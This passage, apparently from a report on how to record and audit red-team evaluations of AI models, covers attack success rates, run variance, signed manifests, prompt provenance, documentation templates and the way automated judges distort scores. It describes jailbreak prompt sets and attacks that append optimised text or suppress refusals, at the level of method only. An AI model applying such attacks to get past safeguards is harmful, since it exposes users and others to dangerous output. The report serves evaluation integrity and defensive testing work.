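The dates matter most for a live service, where a developer can replace a filter without renaming the product. SecureBio's results depended on the variant and the week of testing, so they would be hard to understand without the dates.

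Failed requests can change a score even when nobody intends to mislead. If 40 of the 500 requests had timed out and the developer had counted them as failed attacks, the 10 successful attacks would give a success rate of 2.0%. Excluding the timeouts would raise the rate to 2.2%, and if all 40 had instead succeeded, it would be 10.0%. Testers should therefore decide how to count failed requests before seeing any results, and report how many there were.

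Leaving out entire runs is worse. If each prompt has an independent 2% chance of success in each run, and the developer publishes the lowest score from five full runs, the expected published score is about 1.3%. The network asks evaluators to tag each log as a debugging run, a development run or a final test, which makes this selection easier to spot if the reviewer receives all the logs.

The record also needs item-level results. For each attempt, a red-team log should contain the base prompt, the exact text sent, the model's answer, the filter's decision and the judge's verdict. The network considers summary statistics alone insufficient and wants evaluators to keep full logs for both the tested model and the judge. A reviewer in the invented case who saw only the total could not tell that the filter had stopped ten harmful answers, or which ones it had missed.

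### Why a hosted model answers differently under the same settings

The network warns that a model's answers to the same request vary even at temperature zero, partly because of batching. At that setting, the model should always choose the most probable next word and so give the same answer each time.

A hosted service groups requests from many users into batches to keep its processors busy. The batch size can change the order in which the processors add long lists of numbers, and the order affects the result because computers round as they go. With three significant digits, 100 + 0.4 rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 still gives 100. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and the total rounds to 101. Real discrepancies are far smaller, but when two words are almost equally likely, a small discrepancy can change whether an answer begins with "Sorry" or "Sure", and every later word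 depends on the first. Testers can't control the batch size because it depends on what other customers are doing at that moment.

Other causes are more persistent. The network lists bugs in the software that runs the model, configuration changes by the provider, and quantisation, which stores the model's numbers less precisely to save memory. It also warns about errors in the chat template, the hidden formatting that separates the user's words from the model's. Any of these can degrade a model without obviously changing the total score. The network gives no figures for these effects.

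Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), a response to draft guidance from NIST, the US standards institute, reports how much AI agents' results vary from run to run. The researchers tested 14 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic in more than 500 benchmark runs and ran each task five times. The same agent frequently produced different outcomes on the same task under identical conditions, though the researchers call these findings preliminary. The comment doesn't separate the effects of hosting from ordinary random sampling, and the agents were doing tasks rather than resisting attacks. The findings are a good reason to repeat a red-team test, but a reviewer can't use them to work out how much of the gap between two attack success rates comes from hosting.

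The Princeton University researchers add a practical reason to look at individual runs as well as their average. A developer has something specific to fix when an agent fails on the same tasks every time, but not when the failed tasks change from run to run.

The network suggests checking for a badly served model by comparing early results with the developer's published scores and investigating substantial discrepancies. This works when the published scores are trustworthy, but it is circular in a release review, where those scores are in doubt. Testers can instead send a small, fixed set of prompts several times at both the start and the end of the test. A clear shift in the results would suggest that the service changed during the test, though a small set will miss small changes.

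### A frozen model or the live service

Testers can avoid much of this trouble by using a frozen model, a saved copy that nobody alters, on hardware and software they control. They can fix the seed, run one request at a time and return to the same copy months later. But the frozen copy lacks the filters, monitoring and account suspensions that an attacker would face in the product. In the invented case, testing the frozen copy gives a rate of 4.0%, which is valid for the model alone but is twice the rate for the released system.

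Testing the live service gives results closer to what customers and attackers will experience. But the developer may change the service during the test or soon afterwards, and then nobody can return to the version that produced the score. The network lists comparability and closeness to actual use as separate principles for designing a test, and testing a live service makes results less comparable while bringing the test closer to actual use.

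For a release review, it is better to freeze the entire system, including the filters and their thresholds, and run the same 500 prompts with the output filter on and off. A shorter test on the live service can then check that the released product behaves like the frozen one. Some protections, such as suspension after repeated abuse, depend on an account's history and need a separate test.

### Hashes and signed manifests

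A reviewer also needs to know that the frozen system is the one the developer released. Comparing cryptographic hashes is a stricter check than comparing behaviour, which can't confirm a match because two versions may answer 500 prompts the same way and differ on the 501st.

A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string. SHA-256, a common one, always produces 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters. Changing a single letter of a system prompt produces an unrelated string, and nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same SHA-256 hash. Two people can therefore check that they have identical copies of a model by comparing 64 characters, without sending the weights.

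A manifest is a list of files with their hashes. For a red-team test, it should cover the weights, the system prompt, the filters and their settings, the tool definitions, the software that runs the model, the test code and the prompts. Before the test, the developer signs the manifest with a private cryptographic key and gives the signed manifest to the reviewer. Anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the holder of the private key signed exactly this list. After the test, the developer adds the hashes of the logs and signs again. At release, someone computes the hashes of the files on the production servers and compares them with the manifest.

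The comparison can detect changes only in the components on the list. If the developer in the invented case hashed the weights and the system prompt but not the filter's settings, every hash would still match after somebody switched the filter off, even though the attack success rate would rise from 2.0% to 4.0%.

Even a complete manifest can't prove that the listed files produced the answers, because a developer could hash one model and run another. It also can't prove that a log is complete. If someone deletes unfavorable rows before hashing the file, the hash will still be valid, and so will the signature if a developer signs only the best of five runs. A signature identifies only the key, so someone with a stolen key can produce signatures that look just as valid. A matching hash also doesn't show whether the prompts were good or the judge was right.

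A hash mismatch does not necessarily mean that the system's behaviour has changed. Saving the same weights in another file format changes the hash but may not affect behaviour. A reviewer who finds a mismatch should ask what changed and, if the answer is unclear, repeat the test.

Advocates of public replay want outsiders to be able to check the test as well as the files. Under their scheme, the hash of each deployed snapshot becomes part of the model's public name, and the developer runs the model so that the same input always gives the same output. The test for the system card runs inside a trusted execution environment, a protected area of a processor that can sign a statement of which software it loaded, and records the complete transcripts and input hashes. The developer then deposits an identical copy of the system with a third party, which reveals it on a preset schedule, for example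 once public models have overtaken it on all the tracked risks.

This would close the gap between the listed files and the ones that ran, if the hardware is secure. It wouldn't stop a developer from rehearsing outside the protected environment until the system passed. Making answers fully repeatable can also slow a service, and the delayed release means the public could check a score only after the decision that relied on it. In the meantime, zero-knowledge proofs could help by proving mathematically that a particular model produced a particular output. Checking a proof doesn't require the weights, but producing one takes far more computation than running the model. A release reviewer with confidential access could get most of the benefit sooner by watching the developer load the system and then running a random sample of the prompts.

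### What the reporting formats ask for

NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced the draft of NIST AI 800-2 on 30 January 2026 and invited comments until the end of March. The draft is voluntary guidance for people who run automated benchmarks, and NIST expects to publish more on other kinds of tests. The network based its own document partly on this draft.

Researchers have proposed shorter formats. *Eval Factsheets* (Bordes, Ross and colleagues, 2025) sets out 27 questions about how a test works. *EvalCards* (Dhar, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues, 2025) reviews 68 papers on evaluation reporting and proposes a format for summarizing one model's results. *EvalCards* is separate from the similarly named *Evaluation Cards* by Reuel and colleagues.

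The table's entry for the NIST draft follows the account in the Princeton University comment.

| Format | Subject of the record | What it asks for about the system and the run |
|---|---|---|
| NIST AI 800-2 draft | An automated benchmark test | Test settings, trials per item and tracking of results; item-level results as something to consider; transcripts as an emerging practice |
| The network's *Best Practice* | An automated test, with red-teaming out of scope | Model version, provider, commit hash, settings, safeguards, logs of the model and the judge, purpose of each run |
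| *Eval Factsheets* (Bordes and colleagues) | The method of a test | Procedure, judge, output settings, level of access to the model, checks such as repeated runs |
| *EvalCards* (Dhar and colleagues) | One model's results on many tests | Languages and types of input; benchmark, metric and prompting method for each score; outside assessments of the tested version |

The network's list comes closest to a run record, although its scope excludes the kind of test at issue here. In the invented case, its question about safeguards would have revealed the filter. NIST's draft treats the number of trials mainly as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty, but the Princeton University researchers want it to make several runs a basic requirement.

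An Eval Factsheet would help a reviewer understand the 500-prompt test, but it documents the method rather than a particular run, so the same factsheet could accompany either the 4.0% or the 2.0% result. Even with a completed factsheet, the method can be hard to repeat. In their sample for MT-Bench, a test of conversation, Bordes and colleagues identify the judge as "GPT-4", one of the ambiguous labels that Reuel and colleagues had to resolve.

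An EvalCard has space for safety results and for footnotes, where a developer could mention the filter. It is easy to read because it is short, but a reviewer would still need the underlying records. The sample card from Dhar and colleagues for OLMo 2, an open model, gives a safety score of 80.6 on a test called Tülu 3 Safety but lists the metric as "N.A.", so a reader can't tell what the 80.6 measures.

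## Recording where the data came from

Suppose the 500 prompts in the invented case came from two places. The developer copied 400 from a public collection, and 4 of them succeeded (1%). Experts wrote the other 100, and 6 of those succeeded (6%). That makes 10 successes in 500, the 2.0% on the card. If the developer had taken 250 prompts from each source and the success rates had stayed the same, the expected score for the same system would have been 3.5%.

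| Public prompts | Expert prompts | Expected successes | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0 | 5 | 1.0% |
| 400 | 100 | 10 | 2.0% |
| 250 | 250 | 17.5 | 3.5% |
| 0 | 500 | 30 | 6.0% |

The score is the average of the two rates, weighted by the number of prompts from each source. It rises by half a percentage point for every 50 public prompts the developer replaces with expert ones. If the developer instead adds another 500 public prompts for the next release, the expected score of an unchanged system drops to 1.5%, which looks like progress on the new card.

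Public prompts may be a fair stand-in for casual misuse and expert prompts for a determined attacker, so none of these rows is the correct score. A reviewer who knows which matters more can weight the rates accordingly. The reviewer needs only the number of prompts and successes from each source, which would fit on one line of the card. The results would still be rough, because with 6 successes in 100 prompts, the underlying rate could plausibly be from about 3% to 12%.

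### The provenance of the test prompts

Provenance is a record of where data came from and what people or programs have done to it since. Here is an invented record for the 500 prompts.

| Field | The 400 public prompts | The 100 expert prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Source | A public jailbreak collection | Written for this test |
| Author | Unknown contributors; two researchers compiled the set | Five contractors with security experience |
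| Date | Written 2023 to 2025; downloaded 3 August 2026 | 10 to 28 August 2026 |
| Method of collection | Download from a hosting site | Writing to a list of 20 harmful topics |
| Licence or consent | Open licence, according to the hosting site | Contracts that give the developer all rights |
| Sampling | 400 at random from 2,000 | None |
| Filtering | Exact duplicates removed before sampling | 140 written; 40 dropped because an earlier model refused them |
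| Synthetic share | 15% reworded by a language model | None |
| Version | Release 2, with the file's hash | Final file, with its hash |
| Chain of custody | Hosting site, data team, test team | Contractors, red-team lead, test team |

The number of authors matters as well as their skill. If one of the five contractors wrote all six successful prompts, the 6% mostly reflects that person's approach, and five other experts might get a very different result. The dates show whether a prompt is old enough to be in the training data.

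Sampling and filtering determine which prompts are missing. The 400 public prompts are a random sample, so they should resemble the 2,000 they came from. The developer dropped 40 expert prompts that an earlier model had refused. If those 40 would also have failed against the new system, the success rate for all 140 expert prompts is 4.3% (6 ÷ 140), compared with 6% for the 100 that remained. A developer could also lower the rate by dropping prompts that had worked before. Either way, the reviewer needs to know how many prompts were dropped and why.

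The licence or consent affects whether the developer may share the prompts with a reviewer. The version matters because maintainers of public collections add, correct and withdraw prompts, so a later download may differ.

The chain of custody lists everyone who held the file and what they did to it. For example, a script that trims long entries to fit a spreadsheet might cut off the part of an attack prompt that made it work. The system would then refuse what was left, and the log would record a failed attack. If the developer also keeps the original file, a reviewer can compare the two and find the missing text.

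### Experts, public sets, models and users

The most important thing to find out about expert prompts is how the experts worked. In their paper on factsheets, Bordes and colleagues compare sources of test data and describe expert material as challenging and high in quality but expensive. How challenging it is depends on the instructions, the time allowed and the pay. It also matters whether the experts could test drafts on the system under test and keep the ones that worked, which would raise the success rate.

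Copying a public set takes little work and lets developers compare results with earlier tests, but its prompts may already be in the training data. The compilers may also have copied from older sets, so the person named on the download page didn't necessarily write the prompts. Two public sets can therefore share prompts, and a developer who merges them will count some attacks twice unless somebody removes the duplicates.

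If a language model wrote any of the test prompts, the record should include the model's version, its instructions, any examples it started from, and the number of outputs that people discarded. Five hundred generated prompts may be 50 ideas in ten wordings each, which is a much narrower test than 500 separate ideas. The model may also refuse to write the worst requests, leaving a milder set than a human attacker would produce.

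Prompts from user conversations come closest to real use, though Bordes and colleagues warn that such data raises privacy concerns and may be unrepresentative. The second problem is particularly serious if the developer finds hostile conversations by searching for those its filter flagged. The sample will then lack the attacks that the filter missed, which a reviewer most needs to see. The record should include how the developer found the conversations, which product and months they came from, and what the users had agreed to.

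### The provenance of the training data

The same fields apply to training data, but nobody can fill them in item by item for billions of web pages. For a web crawl, the developer can instead record the dates, the rules for including and excluding sites, and each filter in the order it ran. The record also needs the contract terms for any licensed data and the notice or consent that covered any user data.

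The record for synthetic data needs to name the model that produced it and give its share of the total data. Tokens are a better measure of that share than documents, because 10% of the documents may hold 40% of the text. The model's terms of use can matter too. *The Data Provenance Initiative* (Mahari, Chen and colleagues, 2023) catalogued the licences of datasets used to fine-tune language models. OpenAI's terms of use accounted for 12.3% of them, second only to one of the Creative Commons licences. Those terms prohibited customers from using the output to develop competing models.

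Developers train a model in several stages, so the record should give the stage at which they introduced each dataset. A few thousand examples of refused requests, used near the end of training, may affect a red-team score more than a vast number of ordinary web pages. Developers can also fully document a safety-training set that small, so a reviewer with limited time should ask for its provenance first.

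### Datasheets for datasets

Before 2018, machine learning had no standard way to document a dataset. *Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2018) proposed one modelled on electronics, where each component comes with a sheet listing its operating characteristics, test results and recommended uses. The datasheet for a dataset is a list of questions about why it was created, what it contains, how it was collected, cleaned and labelled, and how it is used, distributed and maintained.

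Several of the questions fit a set of attack prompts well. Creators have to explain whether the data is a sample from a larger set and, if so, how they drew it. They also have to say who collected the data, how much the collectors were paid, and whether the creators kept the raw version. If the data relates to people, creators have to state any limits on how long they may keep it.

Gebru and colleagues refined the questions over about a year, partly by testing them with product teams at two large US technology companies. The teams tended to avoid legal and ethical questions when these were grouped in their own section, so the final version spreads them across the other sections. The questions also discourage yes-or-no answers. A developer designing an internal form for red-team data could copy both ideas.

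A datasheet is a description of a dataset by its creators. Gebru and colleagues did not intend it for tracking provenance or versions, or as proof of what the dataset contains. If a datasheet describes 100 of the invented prompts as expert-written, a reviewer who wants to check that still needs the contracts, the drafts and the dated files.

### The template in NIST's draft

NIST's draft AI 300-1, *Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation* (Amironesei and Dunietz, 2026), came out in July and sets out a more formal template. It covers datasets used for evaluation as well as training, so it applies to a set of red-team prompts. Using the template is voluntary, but a publisher who leaves out a "required" field can't claim to follow it.

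The draft has a flexible basic template and a stricter default profile that adds more detailed fields. The table summarises the default profile for datasets, with the main conditions in brackets.

| Part of the profile | Required | Recommended | Optional |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying descriptors (required) | Description; version of the documentation; version and release date of the data (if outsiders can get it); decommissioning date (if planned); attributions (if the terms demand them) | Name; creators; contact, source address and citation (if outsiders can get the data) | Authors of the documentation; cryptographic signature |
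| Intended use (recommended in some cases) | None | Intended task (if defined); limitations (if known and not obvious) | Domains; expected uses; unsuitable uses |
| Usage rights and restrictions (required in some cases) | Licence (if outsiders can get the data under terms) | Licence in other cases; payments and rightsholders (if any) | None |
| Composition and provenance (required) | Sensitive data (if personal data is known to be present); period described (if the data covers events in a specific period) | Type of data; sources; annotation and annotators; consent, synthetic data and preprocessing (where they apply) | Size; splits; structure and formats; acquisition method; collection dates; sampling; chain of custody; quality control |
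| Evaluation (required in some cases) | Validation (if the dataset has a defined use); risk analysis (if there is public documentation of harm from this dataset or similar ones) | Data analysis | Charts |
| Maintenance and monitoring (recommended in some cases) | None | Incident reports, versioning policy and deprecation policy (where they apply) | Distribution; maintainer; storage; change log |
| Governance (recommended) | None | Documentation practices and quality control | Compliance frameworks; review processes; data rights; funding; terminology |

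The default profile requires composition and provenance, but under NIST's rules a required heading only has to contain something. The developer in the invented case could write "500 text prompts from public and expert sources" and leave out how many came from each, how they were sampled and when they were collected. OpenAI's one-sentence description of GPT-5.2's training data would probably satisfy this heading too. Most of what a reviewer needs to interpret the 2.0% is optional, including the sampling, the collection dates and the chain of custody.

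The annotation field, which covers the labelling rules, is recommended. The splits field is optional, even though a reviewer needs it to tell test data from training data. A publisher has to fill in the sensitive-data field only when the dataset is known to contain personal data.

No field is specifically for retention periods. The closest are the decommissioning date, the storage field and the deprecation policy, which cover where the data is and when the provider stops supporting or circulating it. A developer could stop circulating the 500 prompts and then keep them for ten years or delete them the next day. The 2018 datasheet goes further because it has a question about limits on keeping personal data.

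The light requirements are easier to defend for a public document than for a confidential evidence package. Amironesei and Dunietz expect public documentation to be less comprehensive than what regulators or business partners receive. They also allow anyone to write a new profile that makes optional fields mandatory. A release review body could write one for red-team data, requiring the number of prompts from each source, the sampling and filtering rules, the collection dates and the chain of custody. The option to write profiles may be the most useful part of the draft for that body, since developers could reuse documentation they had already prepared.

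The July draft does not cover whole systems because NIST considers the methods for documenting them less mature. NIST's *Extended Outline* (2025) had noted that the original topic might include whole systems and proposed narrowing it to datasets and models. The draft defines a model as only its architecture and parameters, so the model's documentation would not cover the output filter that stopped half the harmful answers in the earlier version of the invented case.

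NIST accepted comments until 16 September 2026 for a revision it called "possibly final". As of early December, the July text appears to be the latest version. After the revision, NIST plans to submit the document to the committee that represents the United States in international AI standards work, where other members may change it again.

### Machine-readable records

A model may draw on several hundred datasets, too many for someone to read every datasheet carefully. *Croissant* (2024) presents a format for describing datasets in a way that software can process. It extends Schema.org, a widely used vocabulary for describing datasets on the web, and marks each property as required, recommended or optional, much as NIST does.

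A Croissant file has four parts. The first holds general information such as the dataset's name, creators and licence, and the second lists the data files. The third describes the structure of the records, including the name and type of each field. The fourth covers machine learning details, such as the splits and which field contains the label. *A Standardized Machine-readable Dataset Documentation Format for Responsible AI* (2024) builds on the format to cover responsible AI documentation.

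For the 500 invented prompts, the most useful addition would be a field giving each prompt's source. Software could match it to the item-level results, report the 1% and the 6% separately, and calculate the score for any other mix. A reviewer with a prose datasheet would have to sort the prompts by hand, if the datasheet gave enough detail.

Developers can't publish many of their attack prompts, but they can still describe them in a standard form. *Croissant Baker* (2026) presents a tool that generates Croissant metadata, with an emphasis on biomedical and other scientific datasets that owners can't upload because of governance rules. A developer could similarly share the description of a prompt set while restricting access to the prompts.

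Software can check that a licence field is present and correctly formatted, but not that the licence is the right one. Gebru and colleagues opposed automating datasheets because they wanted the work of answering the questions to make dataset creators think about their choices, and perhaps change them. It seems sensible to let software fill in the counts, file formats and hashes, and to have people explain the sampling and filtering.

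In October, NISO (2026), a US standards organisation for libraries and publishers, announced that it would develop a metadata model for provenance and attribution in AI systems.

### How often the records are missing or wrong

Dataset creators tend to document the purpose of their data better than its origin. *Completeness of Datasets Documentation on ML/AI repositories* (2025) compared the sections of dataset documentation on public repositories and found that the section on uses was the most complete, while the sections on collection and processing were the least complete. A reviewer would need the collection and processing sections to work out how the invented developer arrived at its 500 prompts.

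The audit by Mahari and colleagues covered 1,858 datasets in 44 popular collections. GitHub, Hugging Face and Papers with Code, where people find datasets, listed no licence for 69% to 72% of them. The team checked papers, code repositories and dataset pages by hand and reduced that share to about 30%, so many of the datasets had a licence that the sites didn't list. The original sources of the text were also hard to find, because the record of them is often lost when datasets are repackaged repeatedly. Volunteers had to go through about 500 papers to recover them.

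Mahari and colleagues also report that the sites' licence information was too permissive in 16% to 29% of cases, often because contributors had mistaken the licence on the code for the licence on the data. On Hugging Face the figure was 27%, or 505 datasets by the paper's counts. For 217 of these, the site gave no licence although their authors had restricted use. For another 164, it listed a licence that permitted commercial use, but the team found no licence. For the remaining 124, or 6.7% of the total, the site listed looser terms than the restrictive ones the authors had chosen. Missing licence information was a much bigger problem than wrong information, at least in 2023.

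A label can also be correct but lack the documents to support it. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,015 datasets labelled with permissive licences, which allow almost any use if the user keeps the licence text and credits. Of these datasets, 96.5% lacked the full licence text, and only 2.3% had both the text and a copyright notice. The creators may well have meant to allow free use, but a reviewer who has only the label can't confirm it.

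Errors and omissions in a dataset's records can also carry over to the models and applications built on it. *Don't Trust the Label* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2026) traced 232,270 chains from a dataset through a model trained on it to an application. In 62.3% of the chains, at least one item had no declared licence. "Share-alike" terms, which require anyone who adapts the data to pass on the same terms, were kept from dataset to application in only 4.7% of the chains that began with them. One popular language model has a permissive licence label even though nine of its 21 declared training datasets have no declared licence and three have share-alike terms.

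The 62.3% is a share of chains, so a few very popular datasets have a large effect on it. The top 10% of unlicensed datasets accounted for 89.5% of the cases in which a model with a definite licence had trained on a dataset without one. The study could also include only models that declare their training data, which 7.1% of models on Hugging Face do, and nobody knows whether the rest are better or worse. Still, a licence label can be very misleading. Books3, a collection of 196,640 books from a pirate library, circulated under the MIT licence, a permissive software licence, although the rightsholders had never agreed to it.

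These audits deal mainly with licences for public data, so they don't show how often developers misrecord the sources of private red-team prompts. But such a mistake could badly distort a score that depends on the mix of sources. Suppose 50 of the 100 "expert" prompts in the invented case were copies from the public collection, and all six successes came from the 50 genuine ones. The expert success rate would then be 12%, not 6%, and the public rate would be 0.9%. With equal weight on the two sources, the combined rate would be about 6.4%, compared with 3.5% under the mistaken record.

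A reviewer can test the record by choosing 20 prompts at random and tracing each one to its original file or author. If one in ten entries gives the wrong source, the sample has about an 88% chance of including at least one error (1 − 0.9²⁰).

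## Labelling guidance and the judge

Suppose the reviewer in the invented case has all 500 prompts, knows where they came from, and can read the answers. The 2.0% still depends on who or what decided that 10 of those answers were successes. If four of the ten gave instructions that would not have worked, the rate is 2.0% under a rule that counts every attempt to comply, but 1.2% under one that counts only answers likely to cause harm.

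Labelling guidance is the set of written rules for settling such questions. Here is an invented example for the 500 prompts, where a language model judges every answer and people check a sample.

| Item | Invented entry |
|---|---|
| Criterion | A success gives the user meaningful help with the harmful request |
| Compliance or likely harm | For weapons, hacking and serious violence, attempted instructions count even if they would fail; for false news and insults, the text must be believable enough to do harm |
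| Borderline examples | Twelve answers, each with a verdict and a reason |
| Scale and cutoff | 1 to 5; a score of 3 or more is a success |
| Material shown | The original request and the whole answer |
| Annotators | Two per answer, with security experience; a chemist for chemical topics |
| Disputes | A third annotator decides; the record keeps all three labels |
| Version | 1.3, dated 4 September 2026, before the test began |
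| Judge prompt | Full text |
| Judge model | Exact version and settings, with a rule for verdicts the software can't read |

*What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) separates whether the model did what the request asked from whether its output could cause harm, two questions that a criterion can mix up. Its guidance weighs them by severity, much like the invented entry above. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), an audit of automated safety judges, uses compliance as its criterion throughout, so malicious code counts as harmful even if it would not run. Either choice is defensible, but scores from the two are not interchangeable.

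Borderline examples help most in cases that the general rule doesn't settle. In one example from Wan and colleagues, the model agrees to explain how to make a bomb and then gives a recipe for a sauce. They count this as a failed attack because the answer doesn't carry out the request. Without the example, an annotator might reasonably count the attack as successful because the model agreed.

A scale needs a description of each level as well as a cutoff. In the *Coin Flip* audit, a level 2 answer seems to engage but redirects the user or avoids direct compliance, and a level 3 answer gives some relevant information with significant caveats. Answers at level 3 or above count as harmful, so the result depends heavily on how annotators tell those two levels apart.

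The guidance should also list the text the judge receives. In Wan and colleagues' setup, the classifier from HarmBench, a public set of harmful requests, reads only the first 1,500 characters of an answer, so it would miss anything harmful after that. OpenAI's moderation tool scored the answer without the request.

What annotators can check depends on their expertise. Wan and colleagues found that someone with programming experience could judge whether code would work, but might accept an invented claim about an unfamiliar country as plausible. The labelling guidance's version date matters because a developer who edits the rules after seeing the answers can change the score, even unintentionally.

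For an automated judge, the prompt is part of the guidance. *Who Drifted* (2026), a paper on telling changes in a judge from changes in the tested system, simulates a silent policy change by giving the same judge model a stricter scoring prompt. The software that reads the verdicts also needs a rule for those it can't read. In a debate experiment in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026), two judge models argued over which of two answers was better. If the software couldn't read a first-round verdict, it recorded a vote for answer A. The logs didn't record how often this happened, so the researchers could not say how much of the apparent gain came from the debate.

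### Eight judges, one set of answers

Wan and colleagues first looked at how researchers define success. They searched major venues in AI, language processing and human-computer interaction in June 2025, found 433 papers, and kept 76 that red-team text-based models or agents. Of these, 66 reported an attack success rate. Only 5 developed their own definition of harm, 23 took one from earlier work, 18 left it to the judge model, and 23 gave none. Some papers fall into more than one of these groups.

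The team then tested whether the choice of judge matters. They took 520 harmful requests from AdvBench, the dataset that the reviewed papers reused most, and ran two attacks on two open models from Meta, Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B, which gave 2,080 answers. One attack adds optimised text to the prompt, and the other alters the model's internal workings to suppress refusals. The first author labelled the 1,040 answers from the added-text attack by hand and found 48 successes, with success rates of 4.2% for Llama 2 and 5.0% for Llama 3.

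Eight automated judges scored the same answers. One looks for 37 refusal phrases and counts an answer as a success if it contains none of them. Three are classifiers, including Meta's Llama Guard 3. The other four are GPT-4o with different prompts, all from the reviewed papers.

| Judge | Llama 2 | Llama 3 | Successes missed, of 48 | False alarms, of 992 | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
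| Hand labels | 4.2% | 5.0% | – | – | – |
| Refusal phrases | 6.7% | 6.3% | 7 | 27 | 0.69 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 6.7% | 5.8% | 3 | 20 | 0.79 |
| HarmBench classifier | 4.4% | 1.9% | 21 | 6 | 0.65 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 3.5% | 7.7% | 35 | 45 | 0.21 |
| GPT-4o, 1–5 scale, no criteria | 4.6% | 4.6% | 16 | 16 | 0.65 |
| GPT-4o, yes or no, no criteria | 4.4% | 5.2% | 10 | 12 | 0.76 |
| GPT-4o, 0–10 scale, with criteria | 6.3% | 6.2% | 7 | 24 | 0.71 |
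| GPT-4o, yes or no, with criteria | 4.4% | 4.6% | 9 | 8 | 0.81 |

The rates range from 1.9% to 7.7% for the same answers. A judge can also match the hand-labelled rate and still mislabel individual answers. On the 1–5 scale, GPT-4o missed 16 successes and wrongly counted 16 other answers as successes. These errors cancel out, so its overall rate is 4.6%, the same as the hand-labelled rate.

That judge's result depends on using a cutoff of 3. When Wan and colleagues counted only answers with the maximum score, as some papers do, the rate fell from 4.6% to 1.3% and kappa fell from 0.65 to 0.31. The 0–10 judge's results barely changed under different cutoffs because most of its scores were close to 0 or 10. A reviewer who has the scores behind a published rate can check in minutes how much the rate depends on the cutoff.

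Llama 2 was more vulnerable than Llama 3 according to one judge, the HarmBench classifier (4.4% against 1.9%), but less vulnerable according to another, OpenAI Moderation (3.5% against 7.7%). After a correction for multiple comparisons, the Moderation difference was statistically significant and the HarmBench difference was not. With hand labelling, the difference between the models was small enough that it could have been due to chance.

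The errors behind the two rankings were different. The HarmBench classifier missed 16 of the 26 successes against Llama 3, and 14 of those were answers to requests for misinformation, such as fake reviews. OpenAI Moderation raised 34 false alarms on Llama 3, and 32 of them contained a refusal phrase. Most were answers to requests about bombs or weapons, and the tool seems to have reacted to the subject even though the model had declined. OpenAI Moderation also has no category for misinformation. The team dropped a ninth judge because it flagged only three answers, none of which was a success. That judge detects toxic language, and harmful instructions are usually polite.

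Large differences appeared whichever judge was used. Under all eight judges, the attack on the model's internals had a success rate 58 to 91 percentage points higher than the added text. A release review is more likely to face small differences, such as 2.0% against 3.0%.

The main weakness is that the first author supplied all the hand labels, so nobody knows how often a second person would have agreed. The first author also wrote the criterion, after labelling a pilot set. With only 48 successes, a few changed labels would noticeably alter the figures for missed successes and kappa. Wan and colleagues treat the labels as one explicit reference point rather than the truth, which seems right. The experiment also used two old models, English prompts from a single dataset, and one model for all four prompted judges. The team left the list of hazard categories out of Llama Guard 3's prompt,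 which may have affected its score. The literature review leaves out industry reports and papers that don't describe their work as red-teaming.

### Reading an agreement figure

Simple agreement is a poor measure when successes are rare. OpenAI Moderation agreed with the hand labels on 960 of the 1,040 answers, or 92.3%. A judge that called every answer a failure would have agreed on 992 of them, or 95.4%.

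Cohen's kappa allows for the agreement that two judges would reach by chance. Its formula is

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

where pₒ is the observed share of agreement and pₑ is the share expected if each judge kept its own success rate but assigned its verdicts at random. The person called 4.6% of the answers successes and OpenAI Moderation called 5.6%. By chance, both would say "success" on 0.3% of answers (4.6% × 5.6%) and "failure" on 90.1% (95.4% × 94.4%), which makes pₑ about 90.3%. Kappa is therefore (0.923 − 0.903) / (1 − 0.903), or 0.21 before rounding the inputs. Perfect agreement gives 1, and chance agreement gives 0.

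Kappa depends on how common successes are, so no single value makes a judge good enough. A hypothetical judge that finds 80% of real successes and wrongly flags 1% of failures has a kappa of 0.79 when half the answers are successes. When only 1.3% are successes, its kappa falls to 0.61, even though its error rates are unchanged. A developer may have validated a judge on a balanced set and then used it on a test with very few successes. The reviewer should therefore ask for the four counts behind the kappa (successes found, successes missed, false alarms and correct rejections) and use them to calculate the error rates.

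### Correcting a rate for the judge's errors

Two numbers describe the errors of a yes-or-no judge. Sensitivity is the share of real successes that it finds, and the false-positive rate is the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes. The observed rate combines them:

observed rate = sensitivity × true rate + false-positive rate × (1 − true rate)

Solving for the true rate gives

true rate = (observed rate − false-positive rate) / (sensitivity − false-positive rate)

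Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to language-model judges. The correction works only if the judge is better than random guessing, meaning that its sensitivity is higher than its false-positive rate.

In the invented case, the judge reported 10 successes in 500. The result depends on which judge it was.

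| | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 80% | 50% |
| False-positive rate | 1% | 0.5% |
| Observed rate | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| Real successes found, on average | 5.1 | 7.6 |
| False alarms, on average | 4.9 | 2.4 |
| Real successes missed, on average | 1.3 | 7.6 |
| Corrected rate | 1.3% | 3.0% |

With Judge A, about half of the ten reported successes are false alarms, and Judge B misses half of the actual successes. These error rates are invented, but real judges have similar ones. In Wan and colleagues' test, GPT-4o with a yes-or-no prompt and stated criteria had a sensitivity of 81% and a false-positive rate of 0.8%, compared with 56% and 0.6% for the HarmBench classifier.

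When successes are rare, the false-positive rate matters a great deal because nearly every answer is a chance for a false alarm. Repeated attempts increase the risk. Suppose Judge A has an independent 1% chance of wrongly flagging each harmless answer, and a prompt counts as a success if the judge flags any of ten attempts. A prompt that never really succeeds then has a 9.6% chance of being counted (1 − 0.99¹⁰). On average, about 48 of 500 such prompts would be counted as successes. The *Coin Flip* audit found this problem with an attack that sampled up to 10,000 answers per request. The attack looked like the strongest in one comparison but became the weakest once the researchers accounted for false alarms.

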